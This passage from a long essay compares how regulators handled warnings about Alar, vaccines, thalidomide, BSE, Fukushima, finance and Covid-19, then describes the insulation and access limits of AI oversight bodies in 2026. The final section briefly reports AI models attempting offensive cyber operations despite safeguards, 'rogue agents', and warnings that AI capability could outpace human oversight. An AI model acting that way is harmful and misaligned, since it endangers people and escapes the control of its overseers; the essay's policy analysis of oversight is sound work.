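Kuran and Sunstein report that the EPA first put the risk at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the NRDC's figure. Demand for apples had collapsed by the time the EPA made its first estimate. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, and the manufacturer stopped selling Alar in the United States. A United Nations panel later concluded that Alar did not endanger people.

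David Rall, a former head of the government's environmental health institute, and the paediatrician Philip Landrigan disagreed, arguing in 1998 that the alarm had rested on solid science. The EPA had announced before the broadcast that it meant to ban Alar. Its lower estimate of the risk was still four in a million, and it normally treated the risk from a pesticide in food as negligible only if it was about one in a million or less. At the EPA's estimated rate, the children the NRDC was worried about would have suffered about 80 to 100 cancers. If preventing each was worth $2 million (an invented figure), a ban would have been worth $160 million to $200 million. The true benefit might have been zero, because the EPA's methods deliberately leaned towards overstating risks. But most of the growers' losses came from the panic, not from doing without Alar. The NRDC greatly exaggerated the danger,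 yet a gradual withdrawal would have been defensible and much cheaper.

The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is a clearer example of experts rightly dismissing an alarm. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and autism and suggested a possible link to the vaccine. Hansen and Tickner note that health agencies around the world kept recommending the vaccine, and that a series of large studies found no association. Most of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for his interpretation in 2004, and The Lancet retracted the paper in 2010. Vaccination rates in Britain fell anyway. One reason may be that the government had recently, and wrongly, assured the public that beef was safe, which made it harder for officials to dismiss a false alarm about the vaccine.

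### The 1976 swine flu programme

In January 1976, thousands of soldiers returned from Christmas holidays to Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. The weather was bitterly cold, the reception centre was crowded, and a respiratory illness spread quickly. Most of the sick had ordinary influenza, but laboratories also found a strain related to the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) reports 13 patients identified with this strain, one of whom died. Researchers estimated from blood tests that about 230 recruits had caught it.

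The CDC's immunisation advisers met on 10 March. The last known patient had entered hospital a month earlier, and two searches of the base since then had found no more cases. But the advisers knew that the virus could pass between people and that nobody under 50 had antibodies to it. Many scientists also believed that a new strain always caused a major epidemic and that influenza pandemics occurred roughly every eleven years, which made one due. All but one of the advisers thought the government should vaccinate the whole population. The dissenter wanted to make the vaccine but store it until the virus reappeared.

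David Sencer, the CDC's director, argued for vaccination in a memo to his superiors, writing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". In his presentation, he compared the threat with the milder pandemics of 1957 and 1968, but an official in the health department separately raised the possibility of another 1918 with the White House. President Gerald Ford then called in the country's leading influenza experts, who voted unanimously to go ahead. According to Hansen and Tickner, many of them felt that Ford had already made up his mind.

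The break-even rule supports buying the vaccine. The programme had a budget of $137 million, and the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of such a loss, it was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 4 to 7 per cent. The purchase was also urgent, because manufacturers grew the virus in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters.

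There was less reason to inject people before the virus had appeared anywhere else. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and four developed symptoms, all minor. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The vaccination programme began in the autumn anyway and reached about 45 million people in ten weeks. The virus never appeared outside Fort Dix. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

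*Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* puts the excess risk of the syndrome in 1976 at about ten cases per million vaccinations. For 45 million people, that is about 450 extra cases. At the disease's usual death rate of 3 to 10 per cent, 14 to 45 of them would have been fatal. The trials could hardly have detected a side effect this rare. But the dissenting adviser had wanted to wait partly because of the general risk of injecting foreign material into 200 million people.

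In *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, the virologist Edwin Kilbourne, another of the government's advisers, still defends his "unyielding position" against stockpiling. He has a point about speed. At 45 million people in ten weeks, vaccinating the whole country would have taken about 44 weeks, and an epidemic could have spread nationwide long before then. A reasonable compromise would have been to vaccinate the people most at risk and hold the remaining doses until somebody found a case outside the base.

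In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) argue that overreacting is better than underreacting when lives are at stake. They concede that the decision to begin vaccinating is open to serious question. The programme came from specialists who found the same theories convincing and gave one colleague's objection little attention. The public had not demanded it. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer in February 1977, and Sencer's successors would have learned from this that a false alarm can end a career.

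### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the FDA to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany and Britain. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a drug after sixty days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey told Merrell that its evidence of safety was inadequate. Each time the company sent more material, she found it incomplete, and the sixty days started again. Merrell's representatives contacted the agency about fifty times and complained to her superiors, who supported her.

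Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the British Medical Journal from a doctor whose patients had suffered nerve damage after taking thalidomide. She asked Merrell about this and for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. Her wartime research on malaria drugs had taught her that a fetus may not process a drug as an adult does. That November the German paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it in Germany. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, some of whose mothers had taken samples Merrell had given doctors as part of its trials.

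Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide because the application was weak, there was a report of nerve damage, and the company could not answer a question she had raised. She did not predict the birth defects. Other sedatives were available, so waiting did patients very little harm. Her refusal would therefore have been the right decision even if thalidomide had later proved safe.

Her superiors' support insulated her from the company, but she remained open to outside experts. A doctor with no connection to the FDA supplied the most useful clue. Public opinion played no part, because few Americans had heard of the matter before the Washington Post reported it in July 1962. Congress then strengthened the law and required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

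The same demand for evidence can keep good medicines from patients. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell found that many useful drugs had reached British patients years before they reached Americans. Delaying a valuable drug does harm, but it is hard to identify the people it would have saved. Well-known successes are therefore as biased a sample as well-known failures. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, but an equally careful reviewer whose suspicions proved groundless would be forgotten or remembered as an obstruction.

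### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often governments regulate dangers that turn out not to exist. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed people in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and articles. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted to reduce the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk was absent. For each case they looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for reviews by national ones, and then for articles in scientific journals.

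| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would create another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were the swine flu programme, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, the slow approval of irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed threats.

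Four in 88 is about 5 per cent, but this does not measure how often warnings in general prove false. The list contains only alarms that somebody had complained about in print, and it omits the many that everyone has forgotten. The definition also excludes alarms that regulators rightly ignored, such as the one about the MMR vaccine, and without these one cannot judge how well experts tell real dangers from imaginary ones. The result also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of those dangers proved imaginary and regulators had acted on each, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent. If one counts only the real risks and the genuine false alarms, false alarms make up one in eight.

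The review counts BSE among the undecided cases because one critic had called it an exaggerated scare. That classification is hard to defend, since vCJD had killed more than 170 people in Britain by the time the review appeared. The case shows how much such judgments depend on who makes them, and the reviewers admit that other researchers might have sorted the cases differently.

The classification first appeared in Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that it called many uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and disputed statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria would make false alarms look rare even if they were common.

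The comparison with missed threats is even weaker, because the reviewers did not search for missed threats in the same way. They relied on case studies that the European Environment Agency had collected because governments had ignored early warnings. The review does show that critics of regulation often call an alarm false when the evidence is against them or still unsettled.

### How hindsight affects judgement

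Knowing the outcome of a decision changes how people judge it. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once something has happened, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to assume that people whose decision turned out badly must have been careless.

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the effect of hindsight on 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. In winter, ice or debris could jam under the bridge and cause a flood that would do $1 million of damage. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 each winter, so hiring one was worthwhile if the annual chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10 per cent.

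One group heard the evidence as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire an operator. The other groups heard almost identical testimony as a trial, in which the city had not hired an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They had to decide whether the city was to blame, and the judge told them to consider only what it could have known at the time. In the planning group, 24 per cent wanted to hire the operator, while 57 per cent of the trial groups held the city responsible for not hiring one. Half of the trial participants also heard a warning about hindsight and were asked to imagine how events might have turned out differently, but this made almost no difference.

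The gap alone does not prove that the trial groups were wrong, because people may also underestimate disasters that have not yet happened. But the testimony supported the planning group's judgement. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous sixty years, so the annual risk would have been about 8 per cent even if high water always caused a jam. However, the participants were students deciding alone, and a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. The Jury Expert reports a similar result from a second experiment, in which Reid Hastie and colleagues described a railway running on a dangerous line. Only 33 per cent of people who did not know the outcome would have stopped the trains, while 67 per cent of those who knew of a crash called the company negligent.

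The legal article *Hindsight Evidence* reasonably counters that an outcome can be evidence about the earlier risk. Suppose an engineer thinks a new bridge is equally likely to have a 1 per cent or a 20 per cent chance of flooding each year. If it floods in its first year, the odds become twenty to one in favour of the higher figure. The flood is evidence that the risk was higher, but it does not show that the city should have known this beforehand.

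The official inquiries into BSE, Fukushima and Covid-19 all began after people had died or lost their homes. Phillips had instructions to judge officials by the knowledge of the time, but similar instructions did not help the students at the mock trial. A reader should therefore give more weight to dated documents than to an inquiry's judgments. TEPCO's flood calculation and John Edmunds's email are strong evidence because they date from before the disasters. An inquiry can search the files for the warning that came true, but officials had to pick it out from all the others, so it also helps to ask which other warnings reached the same officials and did not come true, such as the IMF's repeated predictions of a dollar crash.

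Hindsight matters most when the original decision was close. In the drawbridge experiment the break-even chance was 10 per cent, and many participants estimated 5 or 15 per cent, so a small shift was enough to reverse the verdict. The case for the cheaper precautions at Fukushima was strong enough to survive any plausible allowance for hindsight. It was less clear at the time whether TEPCO should have shut the reactors in 2008, or whether Britain should have locked down on 16 March 2020 instead of a week later, and an inquiry that sounds certain about decisions like these deserves more doubt.

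## What the four failures share, and whether insulation caused them

Hindsight can exaggerate how obvious a danger was, but in each of the four failures the responsible body set aside a dated warning from someone with relevant knowledge. Identifying the earliest serious warning takes some judgement, because vaguer worries usually came before it and clearer ones after.

| | BSE | Fukushima | Finance | Covid-19 in Britain |
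|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Earliest serious warning** | February 1989: if the risk to people was not remote, the implications would be "extremely serious" | July 2002: a great earthquake could happen off Fukushima | 2002–03: fast credit growth with high asset prices tends to precede banking crises | 10 February 2020: about 1 per cent of infected people would die |
| **Who gave it** | The Southwood Working Party, as a caveat | A Japanese government earthquake body | Economists at the BIS in Basel | Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College |
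| **Who set it aside** | MAFF and the Department of Health | TEPCO, with NISA's acquiescence | Most central bankers and supervisors | Ministers and the health department |
| **Delay before action** | Nine months to the offal ban, seven years to a public admission | More than eight years, until the disaster | About five years, until the crisis | Five weeks to voluntary measures, six to lockdown |
| **Insulated from** | Outside scientists and the public | The public | Voters and, in part, outside analysts | The public and, in part, outside scientists |
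| **Reason for waiting** | No evidence that people could catch it | Geologists disagreed about where great earthquakes could strike | Nobody could identify a bubble reliably | Restrictions would work best nearer the peak |

The length of a delay is a poor guide to how reckless it was. The Japanese government estimated that a great earthquake would occur off Fukushima about once in 530 years, which put the chance of one between July 2002 and March 2011 at under 2 per cent. A company that waited that long would nearly always have seen no such earthquake, and its managers would have concluded that waiting was safe. In Britain, infections were doubling every three and a half to five and a half days by March 2020. At that rate they would double six to ten times in five weeks, so a delay was almost certain to cause more deaths.

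### Missing evidence and missing scenarios

The four failures all involved accurate information, but little of it was good evidence of safety. British ministers said in 1989 that there was no evidence BSE could infect people, and TEPCO said there was no record of a great earthquake off Fukushima. Banks relied on figures from years when house prices had risen. In February 2020, nearly every confirmed British Covid-19 patient had a link to travel.

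Finding nothing is reassuring only if the search would probably have found the danger had it been there. For a search that never gives a false positive, the rule is

odds of danger afterwards = odds beforehand × (1 − d)

where d is the chance that the search would detect a real danger. For BSE in early 1989, d was almost zero, so the lack of human cases should have left everyone's estimate where it was. The British testing rule of early 2020, which missed most local infections, had the same defect.

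Fukushima is less clear-cut. Four centuries of good records had about a 53 per cent chance of including an earthquake that strikes once in 530 years. A geologist who began by giving even odds that such earthquakes happened there should still have put the chance at about one in three after finding none. Health agencies used almost the same words as MAFF when they said there was no evidence that the MMR vaccine caused autism, but they had much better reason to, because they could point to several large studies that would very probably have found any important link.

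More data would not have helped where the danger was missing from the model. Fukushima is the clearest example, because TEPCO's 5.7-metre estimate left out the kind of earthquake that caused the disaster. Supervisors who checked banks one at a time and planners who prepared mainly for influenza had the same problem. BSE fits the pattern less well, because the Southwood Working Party wrote down what would follow if its analogy with scrapie was wrong.

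Every model leaves things out, and most of the omissions don't matter. A model can also predict a danger that never arrives, as the theory that pandemics come every eleven years did in 1976. The common failure in these cases was that hardly anyone with authority asked what would happen if the model was wrong, and how much it would cost to prepare.

### Lost caveats and conflicting duties

Caveats disappeared most completely in the BSE affair, where a judgement based on a "paucity" of evidence became a one-sentence assurance within two months. At Fukushima, TEPCO kept its 15.7-metre figure from NISA until March 2011. SAGE's agreed minutes hid how much its members disagreed in March 2020, but ministers had seen estimates of the death toll by then.

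Lost caveats explain much less of the failure in finance. The IMF did put its worries under cheerful headlines, but Raghuram Rajan and the BIS economists made their arguments in person to central bankers. The central bankers heard the whole warning and disagreed with it, so better reporting would not have changed their response.

MAFF and METI, the ministry above NISA, each had a dual mandate to promote an industry and regulate it. Britain's Financial Services Authority had a weaker version, since it had to consider London's competitiveness. (The Federal Reserve's "dual mandate" refers instead to high employment and stable prices.) Neither SAGE nor NERVTAG had an industry to promote, yet Britain still responded late to Covid-19. A regulator can fail without a dual mandate, so separating the two duties removes only one source of error.

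### Fear of causing alarm

An official who expects people to panic will want better evidence for a frightening statement than for a reassuring one. Even if nobody lies, a slight preference like this adds up over several layers of an organisation. Suppose a ministry receives equal numbers of alarming and reassuring reports, and each report passes through five officials, who let through every reassuring report but each hold back one in five of the alarming reports they receive. Only about a third of the alarming reports reach the minister, and they make up about a quarter of what she reads. She will think that expert opinion favours reassurance by three to one when it is evenly divided.

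There is strong evidence that this fear shaped the handling of BSE. The Phillips inquiry described the government's approach as "sedation", and Southwood admitted choosing his words to avoid a vaccine scare. According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, the inquiry found that by September 1994 new research had significantly changed the scientific assessment of the risk to people. At least some of those who spoke for the government knew that people might have caught the disease before the offal ban. They did not tell the public that the assessment had changed, and kept repeating that beef was safe, sometimes without qualification. One witness called this "leaning into the wind", meaning that it was supposed to balance alarmist reporting. But officials were withholding the information that would have shown whether the public was overreacting.

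The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*, published the same day as the inquiry's report, gives protecting beef exports as a second motive. Both motives led to the same statements, so it is hard to know how much each contributed. But worry about vaccination had nothing to do with exports, which suggests that fear of alarming the public would have had some effect by itself.

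The evidence for Fukushima is also good, but much of it concerns different fears: TEPCO's fear of lawsuits and shutdowns, and the regulators' fear of contradicting their past promises. TEPCO described its "latent fear" only in 2012, when it had an interest in seeming contrite, but two official investigations reached findings consistent with this admission.

The evidence is moderate for Covid-19. British officials worried about seeming alarmist after the mild pandemic of 2009, and Ferguson kept his warnings measured until March. Supporters of the "behavioural fatigue" argument feared that people would tire of restrictions and do too little, not that they would panic. The WHO denied airborne spread for other reasons.

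The evidence that fear of causing alarm kept regulators quiet is weakest for finance, even though that fear is most reasonable there. If a regulator says a bank is weak, depositors may withdraw their money and make it fail. In 1998 three senior American officials did object that merely asking questions about derivatives might unsettle existing contracts. But the Federal Reserve's transcripts from before the crisis mostly show people who did not recognise the danger, and give little reason to think they saw it and kept quiet.

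People sometimes overreact to news of a risk, as they did in the 1989 scare over apples. British beef sales also collapsed in March 1996, but seven years of assurances had just proved false. The Food Standards Agency later reviewed the rule on older cattle in public, and ministers relaxed it without an outcry. These two policy changes happened under conditions too different to prove that candour prevents panic, but they are evidence against the assumption that candour causes panic.

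Officials can also reassure the public and still take precautions, as ministers did with the offal ban, but this works badly when the precaution depends on people who have heard the reassurance. Kuran and Sunstein's safeguards would not have justified the secrecy either, since they included a public website on hazards.

### Capture, groupthink, politics and uncertainty

Regulatory capture is the best single explanation for Fukushima, where NISA let the power companies help write the standards it applied to them. It also explains part of the financial crisis, though many regulators believed in light supervision without prompting from banks. MAFF was considerate towards the meat trade but still imposed two costly bans on it. There is no sign that any industry delayed the British response to Covid-19. Where capture occurred, the regulator had too little insulation from industry, which is a different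 fault from too much insulation from the public.

Groupthink fits the IMF's economists and Britain's pandemic planners, but people apply the word too freely to the other cases. SAGE's members argued with each other in March 2020, and Yukinobu Okamura objected openly at NISA in 2009. The Southwood Working Party had no dissenting specialist to suppress.

Politicians made some of the worst decisions. Congress stopped Brooksley Born's inquiry into derivatives, and British ministers took ten days to move to lockdown after learning that hospitals could not cope. But the BSE inquiry attributed few mistakes to ministers, so political interference cannot explain all four failures.

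The scientific uncertainty was real in all four cases, and it is a good defence of many of the estimates but not of what the regulators did next. Somebody who doesn't know how large a danger is has more reason to take cheap precautions than somebody who knows it is small. Removing spinal cords properly, sealing basement doors, asking banks who owed what to whom and expanding laboratories were all cheap compared with the possible losses.

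The same comparison removes much of the worry about hindsight. That worry matters most for close or very costly decisions, such as shutting the reactors or raising interest rates to burst a bubble. Even if we leave those decisions out, the regulators still neglected cheap precautions.

### Whether more public pressure would have helped

Public fear of a danger depends partly on what kind of danger it is. In *Risk, Courts, and Agencies*, Gillette and Krier (1990) discuss "public risks", which are man-made threats to health or safety that come from central or mass production, affect many people and are largely outside their understanding and control. People seem especially averse to such risks. They condemn nuclear power stations but not conventional ones, and they protest at wearing a seat belt in a car but fasten one without complaint in an airliner.

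This suggests in which cases public pressure was likely to push regulators in the right direction. A nuclear plant is clearly a public risk, and contaminated cattle feed from industrial mills is close to one. A natural disease counts as a private risk in this scheme, and a bank's thin capital does not threaten anyone's health.

The BSE affair fits the prediction. In 1990 people were worried enough about beef that the agriculture minister offered his daughter a hamburger on television, and the Phillips inquiry thought the concern Richard Lacey aroused had been beneficial. More public concern would probably have led to stricter enforcement in slaughterhouses, but it might also have led to the slaughter of whole herds, at enormous cost.

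Many people already feared nuclear power before the Fukushima accident. Opponents had gone to court, and more pressure of that kind could have made TEPCO more secretive. Outsiders lacked the calculation that produced a tsunami height of 15.7 metres. The owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant acted on a published tsunami estimate, so publishing the 15.7-metre figure would probably have achieved more than another protest.

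In finance, public pressure would probably have made things worse, because the boom was popular. In the Covid-19 case, whether public pressure would have helped depends on the date. In mid-March many people in Britain wanted the government to go further, and their demands helped to get Ferguson's modelling published. But the most damaging neglect came in February, when the task was to build up laboratories and contact tracing, which the public rarely demands.

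Gillette and Krier compared expert agencies with courts and concluded that advocates of sweeping delegation to experts had "utterly failed to carry a reasonable burden of proof". They were just as sceptical of participatory democracy. The four cases mostly support their scepticism of both, but offer less support for relying on courts, because at Fukushima the threat of litigation gave the company with the best information a reason to hide it.

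### Kahan's objection and Sunstein's reply

So far the argument has treated the public as a source of pressure that may be right or wrong about the facts. The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks this misses what people are doing when they worry about a risk. He was criticizing Sunstein's book *Laws of Fear* (2005), which argued for giving more authority to politically insulated experts who would weigh costs against benefits.

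In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) objected that Sunstein had ignored cultural cognition, which is people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their values. For example, people who care most about equality tend to think nuclear power is dangerous, while strong individualists tend to think gun control is. Cultural cognition explains why disputes about climate change, guns and nuclear power mainly divide the public, and divide experts too, which Sunstein's account does not easily explain. If fears express values, a regulator who dismisses them as mistakes also dismisses the values, and the law moves away from citizens' views of a good society.

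Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, adds that emotion helps people recognise what is at stake for things they care about. Nuclear power troubles some people partly because it means leaving toxic waste to later generations. He argues that factoring in the chance that those generations will solve the problem does not answer this concern. He also doubts that experts' own judgements are free of emotion, and points out that knowing the size of a risk gives experts no special insight into the values that laws should express.

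To test the idea, Kahan and his colleagues asked people about nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials. About 80 per cent had heard little or nothing about it, but close to 90 per cent had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings had more influence on people who already knew something about the subject than on those who did not, and more on people who received information before giving their views than on those who received none. If feelings were only a substitute for knowledge, they should have mattered most to the people who knew least. Kahan says the study does not settle the question.

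Sunstein replied that where cultural cognition produces beliefs about facts, it is largely a result of bounded rationality, the ordinary limits on people's information and reasoning. Officials should respect people's values, he wrote, but "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact". Kahan quotes this reply in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), a talk about the dispute and the research that followed. Kahan and Slovic insisted in their rejoinder, *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (2006), that cultural worldviews pervade expert assessments as well as popular ones, and that democracy forbids simply dismissing the popular ones as products of bounded rationality.

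Kahan's group then spent a decade studying whether careful reasoning weakens the effect. In several surveys, the people most disposed to deliberate thought were the most polarised on subjects such as climate change and fracking. If that is right, technical ability may only make people better at defending conclusions that suit their values, which would be worrying for expert committees.

Later work has cast doubt on the finding. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, tested a large probability sample of Americans and found no such link. *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”* also failed to reproduce the effect, though it did find that people in general engage in motivated reasoning. It is therefore doubtful that skill with numbers makes people more biased, but the large survey gave no sign that it makes them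 less biased either. The way members of the public reason is also an imperfect guide to how specialists think about their own subject.

The break-even rule helps show where each side is right. Sunstein has the better argument about the probability of harm and the share of the loss that a precaution would prevent, because voting cannot change either. Kahan has the better argument about the size of the loss and the cost of the precaution, which are partly matters of value because they depend on how bad people think a certain kind of death is and who they think should pay to prevent it.

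Southwood's group mixed the two. It estimated the probability, but it also left out a broad offal ban because it thought the ban was a "no-goer", a judgement about what MAFF and the meat trade would accept. The public was entitled to a say in that judgement but never got one, because the judgement reached them as a scientific finding. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission did something similar when it required preparation for any tsunami one could "appropriately" expect but left "appropriately" undefined.

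Kahan's theory explains less about the factual errors. Nobody has shown that officials who trusted the scrapie analogy, or managers who doubted the earthquake forecast, did so because of their views on equality or individual freedom. The interests of their institutions are a simpler explanation. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues also concede that Sunstein's plan may have a good defence, which is that expert cost-benefit analysis keeps divisive contests between ways of life out of the law. That defence assumes experts will be open about the values they use, but in the BSE and Fukushima cases they were not.

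### Which kinds of insulation did harm

Insulation from outside experts has the worst record. The Phillips inquiry thought MAFF would have benefited from recruiting experts from the wider scientific community, and the WHO gave too little weight to what physicists said about airborne spread. By contrast, Frances Kelsey found her best clue about thalidomide in a letter from a doctor she had never met. But access to outside experts is not enough, as Okamura's unanswered objection at NISA showed.

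Secrecy towards the public also did harm in the BSE and Fukushima cases, and probably did some in early 2020. A regulator can be independent of the public without being secretive, by publishing its evidence and reasons while still refusing public demands, as health agencies did with the MMR vaccine. Insulation from those demands, which Kuran and Sunstein mainly wanted, does not seem to have caused any of the four failures by itself. It could have been useful in finance, but the Federal Reserve had that protection and did not use it.

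Regulators did better when they were insulated from industry. Kelsey could repeatedly refuse Merrell's application because her superiors supported her, whereas Born's agency lost its authority over most private derivatives after she questioned a profitable market.

The record of politicians is less clear. Congress was wrong to stop Born, and British ministers were slow, but the Danish prime minister closed schools before her own health authority would recommend it. British ministers also banned cattle offal although their scientific advisers had not asked for this. Four failures also cannot show whether insulated bodies miss more dangers than exposed ones do.

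## How AI oversight bodies are insulated, and how they have handled warnings

Most of the bodies that now look for dangers in AI can examine a new model only if the company that built it agrees. Japan's nuclear regulator similarly depended on the industry. The AI bodies focus on the most capable ("frontier") models and increasingly on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The table describes the main bodies as of early December 2026.

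| | UK AI Security Institute | US testing centre | EU AI Office and scientific panel | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who controls and funds it** | The science department | The Commerce Department, with growing White House control | The European Commission, which also appoints the panel | A private non-profit, funded by donations |
| **Access to models** | Companies volunteer it | Companies volunteer it | The Commission can demand it | Companies volunteer it |
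| **Publication** | Publishes many findings | Public reports paused since June 2026 | May publish, but must protect trade secrets | Publishes, sometimes with the company's approval |
| **Power to compel** | None | None | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | None |

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it has no legal independence from ministers. Its access to models is a greater weakness. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access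 returned after 17 days, but the episode showed that a foreign government could interrupt AISI's main source of information.

AISI is fairly open about what it finds. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI tested it on a cyber-attack exercise that AISI staff had expected to use for several months. The model solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. AISI told the prime minister first and published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI began selling the model. OpenAI replied that the public version had stricter safeguards than the one AISI tested. The late publication may therefore have done little harm, but AISI could not have delayed the release even if the safeguards had been poor.

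A broader warning followed a similar route that week. The AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that the institute called itself "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham told a committee of MPs on 30 November that the institute believed this but was not certain, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* records. The institute's caveat reached Parliament, whereas ministers had quickly dropped the Southwood Working Party's caveats about BSE. Because the letter was public, anyone could compare Burnham's summary with the original.

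In response, Burnham promised to chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He also wants developers to report incidents and let independent experts assess their risk management, and he hopes the G20 governments will agree on safeguards in Manchester in November 2027. These plans do not yet give AISI a legal right to see a model.

The letter also probably would not have had this effect by itself. A cyberattack had just disabled many of the online services of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits to millions of people, and Burnham said that the attackers had used AI. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's view that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. It also quotes the journalist Tom Ough's view that it took both the attack and the letter to get him exercised about AI.

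The October budget had already given AISI an extra £120 million. It also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026).

### The American testing centre

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its purpose changed with the first renaming. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "pro-innovation". NIST, the standards institute that houses it, describes the centre as the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. The Commerce Department exists largely to help American business, so the centre has a mild form of the dual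 mandate that MAFF and METI had. It does not write or enforce rules, so any conflict would show mainly in what it tests and what it tells the public.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The companies had agreed to these tests voluntarily. The Commerce Department later removed a web page about its testing agreement with Microsoft, Google and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

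On 2 June President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that gave other agencies the lead in judging models. The order requires officials to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models exceed the threshold. Companies that choose to take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order bars the use of these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

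The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that this leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short. It also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can evidently put strong pressure on a company, but the order does not commit it to doing so in any particular circumstances.

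Later in June, unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that officials had directed the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An early protest from Republican Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), argues that published findings help outside researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause and explain the loss of two directors. Khanna (2026) writes that one was ousted after four days in April and his successor resigned in July after three months. Despite the pause, the centre and AISI published a joint assessment that month of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that its safeguards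 did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The White House also withheld its voluntary testing framework, which it finalised in August but had not published by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a published test would help attackers choose a model and developers could train their models to pass it, as banks might prepare for a published stress test. But this does not explain why the scheme's rules or the centre's other findings have to be secret too.

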